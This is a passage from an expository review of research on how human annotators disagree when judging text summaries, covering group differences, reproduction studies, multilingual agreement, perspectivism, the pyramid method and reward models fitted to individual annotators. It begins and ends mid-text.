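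Another approach is to ask whether a summary answers the reader's own question. For *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people, including researchers, nurses and students, to ask about research relevant to their work and judge the summaries written in reply. With the stronger of two language models, the odds favoured a summary tailored to the reader's role and expertise over a generic one by 1.86 to 1, though the confidence interval ran from 1.01 to 3.42. The researchers did not use agreement between readers as a check on quality, because they expected people with different backgrounds to disagree about the same summary. A test like this could reveal a group whose needs a summariser repeatedly fails to meet, but it would need far more than 20 people.

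If such a group exists, developers have to decide how much weight to give it. Training normally minimises average loss, where the loss measures how badly a system's output fits people's judgements. With $p_g$ as group $g$'s share of the data and $L_g$ as its average loss, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \sum_g p_g L_g(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the system's adjustable settings. A group that supplies 2% of the data has only 2% of the influence. Jørgensen and Søgaard suggest minimising the loss of the worst-served group instead:

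$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Suppose 85% of readers belong to one group and 15% to another. One summariser disappoints 40% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller. A second disappoints 45% of the larger group and 48% of the smaller. The first disappoints fewer readers overall, 43% against about 45%, but the second disappoints a smaller share of its worst-served group, 48% against 60%.

In the biography study, a developer would choose MatchSum over TextRank under either goal. Of the four groups defined by age and gender, young women would be the worst served if everyone received MatchSum's summaries, with 48% preferring TextRank's. If everyone received TextRank's summaries, older women would be the worst served, with 57% preferring MatchSum's. Jørgensen and Søgaard did not train a summariser to minimise the worst group's loss, and they say they can only speculate about what one would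 be like.

Such a system would need much better data than theirs. With only 27 judgements from young Hispanic raters, chance alone could make them look like the worst-served group. Careless rating is a bigger danger, because no summariser can match random clicks. A group with many inattentive raters will have a high loss whatever the system does, so training will give the most weight to the least reliable judgements. Developers could reduce this problem by comparing each group's loss with the lowest that any system could achieve for it, but they would need repeat judgements to estimate that minimum.

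Someone also has to choose the groups. If 30% of readers want more detail than the rest and are spread evenly across ages, genders and races, every demographic group will have the same loss, so minimising the worst group's loss would not help those readers.

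## Repeating one study with annotators of different education and language

The biography study did not record its raters' education, and all of them were American. In *ReproHum #0043-4*, Lango, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) had four groups of annotators, who differed in education, field and native language, rate the summaries from an older study. All four groups gave the machine-written summaries much lower scores than the original annotators had. Lango and colleagues attributed this to the original annotators' background in language technology. That is plausible, but the four groups also rated the summaries after ChatGPT had become popular, and each group had only four people.

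### Ten meetings, seven summaries each

Feng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Language Model as an Annotator*, had a language model mark keywords, redundant remarks and changes of topic in conversations before a summariser read them. One of their tests used transcripts of about 5,000 words each, from meetings about the design of a remote control.

Their four annotators rated seven summaries for each of ten meetings. A person wrote one of the seven, and the other six came from PGN, a basic summariser; four versions of PGN that each used either one kind of mark-up or all of them; and HMNet, a rival system built for meetings. All four annotators scored each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, conciseness and coverage, and said whether it was good overall. They were all Chinese PhD students who worked on text generation or summarisation.

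Lango and colleagues used the same ten meetings and the same summaries. Three of their four groups rated only informativeness, meaning whether a summary contains the key information from the conversation. The fourth answered all the original questions. The table shows average informativeness scores.

| Annotators | Questions | Human summaries | HMNet | PGN | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
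| 2021: Chinese PhD students in language technology | 4 | 4.70 | 3.52 | 2.92 | 0.48 |
| PhD students from outside computing, native speakers of neither English nor Chinese | 1 | 4.60 | 2.68 | 1.53 | 0.19 |
| Computing graduates, native Chinese speakers | 1 | 4.65 | 2.23 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| Computing graduates, native English speakers | 1 | 4.70 | 2.90 | 1.90 | 0.13 |
| Computing graduates, native Chinese speakers | 4 | 4.68 | 3.08 | 1.88 | 0.05 |

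Every group ranked the human summaries first, HMNet second and PGN last, though in one repeat PGN tied with one of its marked-up versions. The order of the four marked-up versions varied. The version with all three kinds of mark-up was the best of the four in 2021, but in the repeats it came first once, second once and last twice, including a tie. These changes probably mean little, because less than 0.2 points separated the four versions in three of the repeats. The differences between PGN and its marked-up versions were not statistically significant in any repeat.

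The annotators disagreed less than the low kappas suggest. Krippendorff's alpha, which can count near misses as partial agreement, was between 0.58 and 0.66 in the first three repeats and 0.38 in the fourth. Much of that agreement probably comes from the large gap between the human summaries and the rest.

The fourth group's answers also suggest that the five-point scale was part of the problem. The group's kappa was 0.05 for informativeness but 0.47 for whether a summary was good or bad overall.

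### Why language technology is the suspect

Lango and colleagues attributed the lower scores, by elimination, to the new annotators' lack of training in language technology. Two of the new groups shared the original annotators' native language, one consisted of PhD students, and one answered all the original questions, but none of these similarities brought the scores back up. Informativeness, averaged over the six systems, was 3.2 in 2021 and between 1.7 and 2.4 in the repeats.

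Such training could affect the scores. Someone who builds summarisers knows that they usually handle an hour of rambling conversation badly, and may give a 3 to a summary that is decent for a machine. Someone without that background may compare the same summary with what a competent colleague would write.

But Lango and colleagues never tested this directly, because none of their groups had the training. It is one of several things that changed between 2021 and the repeats:

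- The original annotators came from the lab, and may have known the people whose systems they were rating.
- They received $10 for the whole job, while the new annotators received about $115.
- They read the instructions in Chinese and entered scores in a text console. Lango and colleagues used an English translation and an online form.
- They had not seen ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022.

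Lango and colleagues acknowledge the last of these in a footnote, and say they don't know whether their annotators had used ChatGPT to summarise anything. Annotators who had would probably have expected more from a machine. The steady scores for human summaries don't rule this out, because people can expect more of machines without changing their opinion of human writing.

Researchers could test the two explanations by having specialists and non-specialists rate the old summaries in the same study. If today's specialists also gave the machine summaries about 3, their training would be the more likely cause. If they gave about 2, the date or the procedure would be more likely. The test would only partly separate the explanations, because nobody can now recruit annotators with the expectations people had in 2021.

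Agreement doesn't always fall steeply when someone repeats a study of this kind. In 2023, Gao, Ruan and Wan repeated a different evaluation of conversation summaries in *A Reproduction Study of the Human Evaluation of Role-Oriented Dialogue Summarization Models*. Their annotators' agreement was 0.40, compared with 0.48 in the original, and four of the original's six conclusions held up.

### Four people per group

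Lango and colleagues also conclude that native language, education and field do not seem to have a significant effect. With four people per group, they could have detected only a very large effect.

The second and third repeats allow the clearest comparison of native languages, because both used computing graduates who answered one question. Native English speakers gave the six systems an average score of 2.1, and native Chinese speakers gave them 1.7. The gap was larger between the two groups of Chinese-speaking computing graduates, who were meant to differ only in the number of questions they answered. Those with one question gave an average of 1.7, and those with several gave 2.4. Lango and colleagues suggest that annotators may score differently when they rate several qualities, though the differences between the group that did so and the other groups were not statistically significant.

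One annotator in the fourth group accounts for part of that gap. This person agreed poorly with the other three, and excluding their scores raises the group's kappa for informativeness from 0.05 to 0.16. Lango and colleagues report average scores with and without this annotator, which imply that the annotator's own scores averaged 3.8 for the human summaries, 3.9 for HMNet and 2.9 for PGN. The other three annotators' scores averaged 5.0, 2.8 and 1.5 respectively.

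A computing graduate without specialist training scored the machines much as the specialists had in 2021. This person may have been careless, though they spent about as long on the task as the others. They may also have been generous. If annotators' average scores typically vary by half a point within a group, two groups of four from the same population will typically differ by about 0.35 points. The gap of 0.4 points between English and Chinese speakers is therefore about what chance would produce.

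Tiredness may have added to the noise, since the transcripts and summaries came to almost 65,000 words, or 159 pages. Lango and colleagues included no attention checks, because a question about a meeting might have hinted at which parts were important. In the groups hired online, they rejected only people who rated the first meeting too fast to have read it.

### What a reader's profession changes

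Lango and colleagues' annotators did not need the information in the summaries they rated. Profession may matter more when people do need it. Readers in the study by Cachola and colleagues needed the information, and they tended to prefer summaries tailored to their role and expertise.

The tailored summary's odds of being preferred fell by more than half when the weaker of the two language models wrote it. The study does not show that people in different professions disagree about the same summary, because a nurse and a materials scientist never judged the same one. The readers' profiles also included what they wanted the information for, so tailoring may have helped mainly by clarifying a vague question.

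Knowing a reader's profile did not make their choices easy to predict. Cachola and colleagues built two automatic scores that had a language model judge each summary's content against the reader's role and needs. Both scores matched the readers' choices slightly less often than chance would. The judging models were fairly weak by current standards, so newer ones might do better. To test whether profession itself matters, researchers could write one summary for nurses and another for materials scientists, and have both groups judge both summaries.

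### Agreement in eight languages

Researchers have collected ratings of summaries in many languages, usually to test automatic measures. Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Summarization Evaluation across Languages*, took 135 texts in each of eight languages and had two systems summarise them. Three crowd workers then compared each summary with a human-written reference. Using a slider from 1 to 100, they marked how much of the summary's information appeared in the reference and how much of the reference's information appeared in the summary.

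The table shows the results for coverage, which is how much of the reference the summary contained. The first column is the correlation between one worker's scores and the average of the others'. The second is the workers' average score on hidden checks, which used unrelated texts and near-copies. The third is the correlation between the workers' scores and the word-overlap measure ROUGE-1.

| Language | Agreement between workers | Score on checks | Correlation with ROUGE-1 |
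|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.83 | 90% | 0.89 |
| Turkish | 0.79 | 97% | 0.83 |
| French | 0.65 | 98% | 0.67 |
| Russian | 0.64 | 98% | 0.58 |
| Indonesian | 0.63 | 97% | 0.72 |
| Spanish | 0.61 | 95% | 0.67 |
| Chinese | 0.60 | 92% | 0.79 |
| English | 0.46 | 90% | 0.62 |

Agreement was lowest in English, the language whose ratings the field has relied on so heavily. This doesn't show that English speakers have more varied tastes, because the workers weren't asked which summary they preferred or what was important in the article. The reference summary was used to define what was important. Koto and colleagues justify using a reference partly by arguing that different summaries of one text don't vary much in content, but the two beach-date summaries give some reason to doubt this.

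Carelessness doesn't obviously explain the result either, since English and German workers did equally well on the checks. But the checks were easy and would have missed slightly inattentive workers. The texts may have made more difference. A program that counts shared words came very close to the German workers' scores, which suggests that many of the German comparisons were easy. Koto and colleagues instead suspect that automatic measures look better wherever the human ratings are cleaner, an explanation that also doesn't involve culture.

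Almost everything else varied along with the language. The English texts came from CNN and the Daily Mail, the Chinese ones were short social media posts, and the remaining languages used other news collections. One of the two summarisers was different for English, Indonesian and Chinese than for the other five languages. French, Russian and Spanish summaries mostly scored low, and small differences of opinion reduce the correlation more when nearly all the summaries are poor. The English workers had to be in the United States, and most of the others had to be in a country where the language was official. There was no such rule for Chinese, because the researchers found no workers in China.

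A newer study makes it even harder to treat agreement as a trait of a language's speakers. In *Beyond N-Grams*, Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025) collected ratings of news summaries in eight languages other than English. Three of these were also in the 2021 study, where agreement on coverage was far higher for Turkish than for Spanish or Chinese. In the new study, alpha for completeness was 0.42 for Spanish, 0.40 for Turkish and 0.35 for Chinese. Alpha for coherence ranged from 0.32 for Turkish and Arabic to 0.71 for Hebrew.

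Mondshine and colleagues had only 36 raters across all eight languages, so a few unusually careful people could account for high agreement. They report one worker for Japanese but also an alpha of 0.61, which is impossible to calculate with a single rater. They also deliberately damaged a third of the summaries to widen the range of quality. This makes automatic measures easier to test, but it raises agreement because the faults are obvious.

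Other multilingual projects have similar problems. In *METAL* (2024), native speakers rated machine-written texts in ten languages. English had the lowest kappa on one scale but ranked fifth on whether a text sounds right to a native speaker. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) covers Indian languages, but its researchers removed the items on which annotators disagreed most before calculating agreement. *mFACE* (2022) recruited 388 raters across 45 combinations of language and region. About 92% had a degree, and for some languages the researchers had to hire native speakers who lived abroad. Such raters may well have different expectations from most readers in their home countries.

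*Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021) describes a translation of SummEval into seven languages that kept the original scores instead of collecting new ratings. Keeping the scores assumes that a summary which satisfied three experts in English would satisfy readers of the translation equally well, which a study of culture would need to test.

### Looking for culture itself

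Few studies seem to have tested directly whether culture affects what people want from a summary. The closest recent one, *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026), is about the morals of stories. Wu and Piper translated plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into 14 languages. For every story in every language, three people from a matching country wrote the moral. Morals for the same story were only slightly more alike when their writers shared a language. The difference was about 0.01 on a similarity score that averaged roughly 0.4.

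Wu and Piper then showed people pairs of morals for five of the stories and asked which best captured the lesson. Readers slightly preferred morals by people who shared their country and language, but they cared much more about whether the moral belonged to the story. They also preferred morals from OpenAI's GPT-4o to every kind of human-written moral, even though GPT-4o's morals varied less between languages than people's did.

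The study was carefully designed. Everyone judged morals for the same stories, recruitment followed the same rules everywhere, and every moral went through an extra translation so that native phrasing wouldn't reveal its origin. But each type of comparison had only 210 choices, for a margin of error of about seven points, so the slight preference could be smaller than it looked or absent. The study also tested morals rather than summaries. Values presumably affect the lesson people draw from a story more than the facts they would keep in a summary, so the study gives little reason to expect culture to have a large effect on summaries.

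Culture could still matter by changing what readers need explained. *Reading between the Lines* (2025) asked people to highlight whatever they didn't understand in English reviews of books from Ethiopia, India and the United States. A summary that leaves a local custom unexplained might suit readers who know the custom but not those who don't, even if both groups agree on what makes a good summary.

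Preferences between chatbot answers are only indirect evidence about summary preferences, and they too are difficult to compare across countries. *CARE* (2025), for example, contains preference data for Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, but the questions about each culture are in its own language, so any difference in the kinds of answer each group preferred might come from the questions. The large Prolific study of chatbot preferences covered only the United States and Britain. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that preferences learned mainly from English-speaking, Western annotators carry those annotators' norms. The concern is reasonable, but the paper argues for it without measuring how much summary preferences differ.

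To isolate the effect of culture, a study would need to give everyone the same texts and summaries. Researchers could translate the post about the beach date and both its summaries into several languages, have bilingual readers check that the translations matched the originals, and ask people in each country which summary they preferred. They would need many such posts from every country in the study, so that no group read only about life in other countries.

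They would also need to recruit the same way everywhere, and match people on age, education and familiarity with the subject. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two countries on a single pair of summaries, a study would need about 1,570 people in each. Having everyone judge many pairs would reduce that number, but four people per country would still be too few.

Finally, everyone would judge some pairs again a few weeks later. Suppose people repeat their own choices 75% of the time, match others from their own country 67% of the time, and match people from other countries 66% of the time. Individual taste would then account for about eight percentage points of the lasting disagreement, and country for about one. If people matched those from other countries only 58% of the time, country would matter about as much as individual taste.

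Even that wouldn't separate culture from language, because a summary can read more smoothly in one translation than in another. Bilingual readers could help. Researchers would randomly assign each of them to one of the languages and check whether their choices changed with the language or stayed close to those of others from the same country.

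## The proposal to keep every annotator's answer

The studies of gender, age, profession and country give little reason to think that an annotator's group is a good guide to which summary they will choose. Individuals may still differ in lasting ways, and a project can only find out if it keeps each person's answers. Perspectivism is the view that differences between annotators can be information, and that data and models should preserve them. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, argued for it across machine learning, from hate speech to medical diagnosis. Applied to summaries, the argument has four premises:

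1. Some disagreement between annotators is stable and reasonable.
2. A majority label deletes it.
3. What the label deletes matters to the people who read the summaries.
4. A model can learn it from data.

If all four premises are true, datasets should include every annotator's answer and models should learn from all of them. The premises are more convincing for some qualities of a summary than for others.

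### Taste, error and the grey zone

Length is the best example of stable and reasonable disagreement. The reader who scans posts and the reader who means to answer one will disagree about the next post for the same reasons they disagreed about the beach date. People can also reasonably differ over emphasis, such as whether to mention the bicycle, and over tone, such as whether to keep the poster's nervous voice or report the facts plainly.

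A reasonable choice may still be unstable, though. In *Part II. The reliability of people in selecting sentences*, Resnick (1961) found that people who picked representative sentences from an article agreed poorly with each other and with their own earlier picks. Resnick suggested that an article may have many equally representative sets of sentences. If so, someone who picks a different set each time has no lasting view of what to emphasise for a model to learn.

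The first premise fails when a summary gets a fact wrong. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, labelled 2,044 sentences from machine-written summaries. One article says José Aldo is about to defend his featherweight title for the eighth time, against Conor McGregor, but a summary calls it McGregor's eighth defence. That is an error however many annotators accept it, and a dataset that kept their votes would train a model to accept it too.

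Some sentences are harder to classify. Another summary credits the golfer Jack Nicklaus with winning the Masters Tournament, but the article mentions only the green jacket that winners receive. A golf fan will accept this, but someone who doesn't know the custom can't confirm it from the article. On average, about 9% of the models' sentences could be confirmed only with outside knowledge. For comparison, about 6% of the sentences by GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, were unfaithful to the source.

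Ding and colleagues gave these sentences a separate category and required annotators to cite a reliable source for the missing fact. This removes most of the disagreement, because annotators no longer have to guess whether outside knowledge counts. It leaves open whether a summary should rely on such knowledge, which may depend on who will read it.

The second premise is true by definition whenever annotators vote. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, add that majority labels can contradict each other even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose three people judge one pair of summaries, and two of them like detail. Three others judge a similar pair, and two of them like brevity. The majority labels favour detail in the first pair and brevity in the second, and a model will treat the difference as noise. The same contradictions arise without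 a vote when a model learns from people's choices without knowing who made them, as with most of the TL;DR comparisons.

There is less evidence for the third premise. Readers lose most if they consistently want something the system could have given them. Length is again the clearest example, because a system can easily offer a short and a long version. In the study by Cachola and colleagues, the readers who preferred tailored summaries had told the system about their roles and needs, so their choices don't show that a model could have inferred their preferences from their votes.

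### One standard or many

Whether a dataset contains annotators' own views depends on what they were asked to give. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive annotation, in which annotators are trained to apply one standard set out in guidelines, from descriptive annotation, in which they give their own judgement. If annotators disagree under the prescriptive approach, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need revising. Under the descriptive approach, disagreement may be what the project was meant to record, but it may also be a mistake.

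To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful, and agreed 74% of the time, with a kappa of 0.20. The second group applied detailed guidelines and agreed 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, but received only a short definition. Their kappa was 0.15, and they tended to disagree about the same posts as the first group. So asking people to apply a standard increased agreement only when the researchers spelled the standard out.

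OpenAI collected the TL;DR comparisons prescriptively, so they are a poor survey of what readers want. Jørgensen and Søgaard used a descriptive approach, asking workers which summary of a biography they preferred. Röttger and colleagues warn against a middle course that neither enforces one standard nor records a clear range of views. SummEval comes close to that middle course. Its experts had to score whether a summary contained the important information, without a rule for what was important, and then reviewed their largest disagreements.

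A summary project can use both approaches if it asks separate questions. It could train annotators to apply strict rules on accuracy, including a rule about outside knowledge, and then ask which summary they would rather read. That would make it easier to tell whether an annotator missed an error or wanted more detail.

Basile and colleagues distinguish weak from strong perspectivism. A weakly perspectivist project collects many answers but then combines them into one label, while a strongly perspectivist project keeps every answer through training and testing. One weakly perspectivist method requires at least 12 annotators per item and discards any item without a statistically significant majority. With 12 votes on two summaries, that takes a split of about 10 to 2, so the method would discard many of the pairs that divide people by taste.

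*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how different people react to political images, defines weak perspectivism as the view that a correct answer exists and some annotators come closer to it, and strong perspectivism as the view that several answers can be valid. Even under the strong form, factual questions have right answers, so no one has to defend the McGregor summary.

### The pyramid method

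Summarisation researchers found a way to use several people's answers long before perspectivism had a name. In the pyramid method, which dates from 2004, several people summarise the same material. Annotators then identify the separate pieces of information in the summaries, called content units, and weight each unit by the number of writers who included it. Nenkova and colleagues use the example of six summaries of an industrial espionage case. All six mention that an executive named Lopez left General Motors for Volkswagen, so that unit has a weight of 6. Only three say this happened in March 1993, so the date has a weight of 3.

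A new summary's score is

$$P = \frac{D}{D_{\max}}$$

where $D$ is the total weight of the units it contains and $D_{\max}$ is the highest total possible with the same number of units. Suppose four people summarise the post about the beach date:

| Content unit | Writer A | Writer B | Writer C | Writer D | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First date tomorrow, at the beach | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
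| Wants tips | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| They will cycle there | yes | yes | no | no | 2 |
| No weather for swimming | yes | yes | no | no | 2 |
| He is nervous | no | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| They met at a festival | no | no | yes | yes | 2 |

The highest possible total for four units is 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 12. A's practical summary and C's more personal one both reach it, so both get a perfect score of 1. If C's summary had been the only reference, A's would have lost marks for leaving out the festival and the nerves.

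However, a summary that mentions the bicycle and the nerves would also score 1, although none of the four writers included both. The weights record how many people wanted each fact, but not that those who wanted the bicycle also wanted the weather.

The method also favours the majority. If B had written the same summary as C and D, the two personal facts would have a weight of 3 each and the two practical ones a weight of 1. A's summary would get 10 of a possible 14, a score of 0.71. It would be just as useful to someone who wanted to give practical advice, but it would score lower because A was outnumbered. Nenkova and colleagues assume that all the writers are equally capable, which is a good reason to give each writer one vote, but not to think that the most popular facts suit every reader.

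The formula does not account for length, so a summary with only the first two facts scores 8 out of 8. Nenkova and colleagues also describe a modified score, which compares each summary with the best possible one of the writers' average length. The two-fact summary would then get 8 out of 12, or 0.67. The modified score had practical advantages in the official US evaluation of 2005, including a closer match with other human judgements, but it penalises short summaries even if some readers want them.

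### Models that keep the votes apart

Soft labels apply a similar idea to votes. According to Basile and colleagues, the simplest way to train on a soft label is to repeat the item once for every vote. A pair of summaries with a 7–3 vote becomes seven examples that favour one summary and three that favour the other. As with any training on pooled votes, the model learns how the votes split but not who dissented.

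Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues gave a language model a separate output for each annotator. The outputs share most of the model, so each benefits from everyone's data, but each has a final layer that learns only from its own annotator's labels. The researchers tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab that a pool of 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post.

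To get a single answer for a new post, they took a majority vote of the 18 predictions. This matched the annotators' majority labels slightly better than a model trained on those labels did, with an F1 score of 59.5 against 57.3. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both false alarms and misses.) The split among the predicted votes also tracked the annotators' actual disagreement better than standard measures of a model's confidence did.

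On a set of Reddit comments labelled for six emotions, separate outputs did better than majority labels on only two of the six. Of the 82 annotators, 29 had labelled fewer than 1,000 comments, too few to learn from. When the researchers left those 29 out, separate outputs did better on four of the six, though the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer decide whose predicted answers count. The developer specifies a jury, for example six men and six women with equal numbers from four ethnic groups. The system draws annotators who fit, predicts how each would rate a comment, and averages the ratings. It repeats this with other juries of the same make-up and reports the median result. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

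Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries to judge toxic comments. Non-white people's share of the jury seats was 2.9 times their share of the annotators of a large toxicity dataset, and the juries changed 14% of the decisions. This supports the third premise because it shows that the choice of annotators affects what users see. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a model that gave everyone the same combined answer.

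*Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) instead groups annotators by their answers. It measures how well each pair of annotators agreed on the items both had labelled, and a clustering program puts people who agreed into the same group. The model then has one output per group. There are usually three groups, because most of the datasets have at least three labels per item. The number of groups therefore depends on how many labels the project paid for, which may have little to do with how many points of view there are.

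Belay and colleagues used 40 datasets in 18 languages. The table shows average scores on an F1 measure that gives each possible label equal weight.

| Task | Trained on majority labels | Best method with groups |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 42.7 | 55.1 |
| Emotion | 45.1 | 49.2 |
| Hate speech | 61.2 | 73.9 |

These gains are less impressive than they look. In Mozambican Portuguese, the sentiment model trained on majority labels scored 26.5, the score a program would get by calling every post neutral. Scores in three other languages fit the same pattern, so training probably failed in all four. In the other eight sentiment datasets, majority labels did better on average, 52.6 to 48.3, although at least one of the models with groups seems to have failed too.

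Only 15 of the 40 datasets had enough annotators to form groups, and in the rest each annotator counted as a group of one. On the 15 datasets with groups, models with an output per group averaged 64.1, against 57.2 for models with an output per annotator. Three sentiment datasets account for most of the difference. Belay and colleagues scored every model against the majority label, so their results don't show whether the groups preserved minority views.

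None of these three studies used summaries, but Nenkova and colleagues designed the pyramid method for summaries, and researchers have fitted reward models with annotator identifiers to the TL;DR comparisons. A reward model that trains on every vote for a pair of summaries in effect learns from a soft label.

### Scoring without one right answer

Accuracy is a poor test of a model that is meant to preserve disagreement, because it counts only one answer as right. Gordon and colleagues cite a toxicity classifier whose score fell from 0.95 to 0.73 when its test included answers from people outside the majority (guessing scores 0.5). Xu and Jurgens's survey describes alternatives that compare a model with the whole spread of answers, each annotator's answers, or the pattern of who agrees with whom.

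Suppose seven of ten annotators prefer the longer summary of the beach date. One model predicts that all ten will, and another predicts that six will. Both are right about the majority. The Manhattan distance separates them by adding up the gaps between the predicted shares $p_k$ and the actual shares $q_k$:

$$d = \sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

The first model gets $|1 - 0.7| + |0 - 0.3| = 0.6$ and the second gets 0.2, where 0 is perfect. For ratings, the Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far apart the scores are. If everyone gives a summary 4 out of 5, the Wasserstein distance is 1 for a prediction that everyone gives it 5, and 3 for a prediction that everyone gives it 1. The Manhattan distance is 2 in both cases.

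In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) used both distances to judge a contest for systems that learn from disagreement. Earlier contests had used cross-entropy, a common training loss, which can give misleading comparisons. Cross-entropy is 0 for a perfect prediction of a unanimous vote but 0.61 for a perfect prediction of a 70–30 split, so a model's average depends partly on how divided the annotators were.

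A model can also predict the correct share of annotators for each answer but assign the answers to the wrong people. If five annotators want detail and five want brevity, a model that swaps the two groups' preferences still has a Manhattan distance of 0. It would also pass a test of who agrees with whom, because the members of each group still agree with one another. Only a comparison with each person's own answers would reveal the mistake, so the contest included one.

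Those comparisons also test the fourth premise, that a model can learn individual views. One task was to predict whether a given annotator would find an online reply ironic. The best system was wrong 28.9% of the time, only slightly better than the 31.6% from always giving the most common answer. Another task was to predict whether an annotator would say that one sentence follows from another. The best system was wrong 12.4% of the time, compared with 34.5% for always giving the most common answer. However, the leading systems on that task also used the annotators' written explanations of their answers, which would not be available for a new text.

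The overall winner did much better when its language model saw examples of an annotator's past answers, while demographic details made almost no difference. No task involved summaries. Every annotator in the test had also supplied training data, so the contest did not show how well the systems would predict a new annotator's answers.

### Objections and replies

Critics can object that perspectivists mistake noise for points of view. Basile and colleagues accept that error and subjectivity are hard to separate, and list as an open problem the question of when they can be separated at all. The 2025 contest illustrates the risk, because its sentence task used the first-round labels from *VariErr NLI*. The annotators later found mistakes of their own in more than a third of the items, so a system could earn credit for predicting answers that they had since rejected.

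Asking annotators to judge the same summaries again can reduce this problem if projects treat a choice as a point of view only when the same person makes it again. But repeat judgements cost more and won't catch someone who consistently misreads the instructions.

The number of labels needed is another obstacle. Röttger and colleagues say that representing the range of views in a population takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, and cite a study that used 641 people to label just 15 examples. But modelling individual annotators depends more on having many labels per person than many per item. In the Gab data, each post had about three labels, while annotators labelled about 4,800 posts each on average.

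For annotators with fewer labels, Xu and Jurgens recommend models that represent each person as a point in a shared space, so that one person's labels help predict those of people with similar habits. Such a model still can't learn much about someone who has judged only a few summaries. And a model of 18 annotators, however accurate, doesn't show how common their views are among readers.

Keeping everyone's answers also creates a privacy risk, especially if the dataset includes demographic details that together identify a person. Xu and Jurgens warn that such data can misrepresent people as well as expose them. Projects can avoid much of this by labelling annotators only with anonymous identifiers, which are enough for separate outputs and clustering. Someone who learns which identifier belongs to a person can still look up all of that person's answers, though this would probably do less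 harm with choices about summary length than with opinions about hate speech.

One objection to juries is that they treat people as samples of their group. Gordon and colleagues reply that their system models each annotator individually, so two Black women on a jury can disagree. But the developer still fills seats by gender and race, which makes sense only if those characteristics are related to the disagreement that matters, and there is little evidence that they are for summaries. It would be easier to justify filling seats by whether people usually choose the longer or the shorter summary, which developers could determine from past choices alone.

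Finally, a system often has to produce one summary for everyone. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues answer that developers can still combine the predicted answers at the end, by whatever rule suits the purpose. A simple majority vote will often give the same result as combining the labels at the start, but developers can also see which annotators were outvoted. If the same annotators are outvoted each time because they want a shorter summary, a length setting would solve the problem. If the outvoted annotators keep changing, no single setting would help, and the majority's choice may be the best available.

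## Reward models fitted to individual annotators

Some people want more detail in every summary they read, and others always want less. A reward model that doesn't know who made each choice has to give both groups the same scores. Suppose 70% of annotators always choose the longer of two summaries and 30% always choose the shorter. As with the seven-to-three vote on the beach date, the model learns to give the longer summary a 70% chance, which means a lead of

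$$r_{\text{long}} - r_{\text{short}} = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

No one in the group picks the longer summary 70% of the time. The model also cannot predict more than 70% of the group's choices, because its scores favour the same summary for everyone, so it is always wrong about the minority's choices.

Training a summariser on these scores makes things worse for the minority. If the original model was equally likely to write either summary, the ideal result of training is a model that writes them in the ratio

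$$\frac{\pi(\text{long})}{\pi(\text{short})} = e^{0.85/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the model writes the longer summary 84% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it does so more than 99.9% of the time. A 70% majority can therefore end up deciding nearly every summary.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove two lemmas about pooled training in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, one of which shows that a reward model flexible enough to fit every training pair will reproduce the share of votes each summary received. They call this majority voting, but the model preserves the split, and the majority preference dominates only when the scores are used to guide a summariser. The lemma is also of little use when a pair has only one vote, as most of the TL;DR comparisons do, because the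 preferred summary then has 100% of the votes.

The other lemma is that the pooled estimate is further from the minority's preference than from the majority's, and its error for the minority grows as the majority does. In the example, the model is off by 30 percentage points for those who like long summaries and by 70 for those who like short ones. If the split were 90 to 10, it would be off by 10 and 90.

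### Three ways to tell annotators apart

Training a separate reward model for each annotator would avoid averaging their preferences, but few annotators make enough comparisons to train one. Researchers have instead tried fitting most of the model to all annotators together and a small part to each individual.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, give each annotator a set of weights. Annotator $i$'s score for summary $y$ of text $x$ is

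$$r_i(x,y) = \theta_i \cdot \psi(x,y)$$

The function $\psi$ turns the text and summary into a short list of $k$ numbers, which is the same for everyone. The list $\theta_i$ holds the weight that annotator $i$ puts on each number. Training finds both from all the annotators' choices together. The numbers come without labels, but suppose there are two of them and they happen to measure detail and ease of reading. The two summaries of the beach date might then score as follows:

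| Summary | Detail | Ease of reading | Score for A (weights 1 and 0.5) | Score for B (weights 0.2 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Longer | 3 | 2 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

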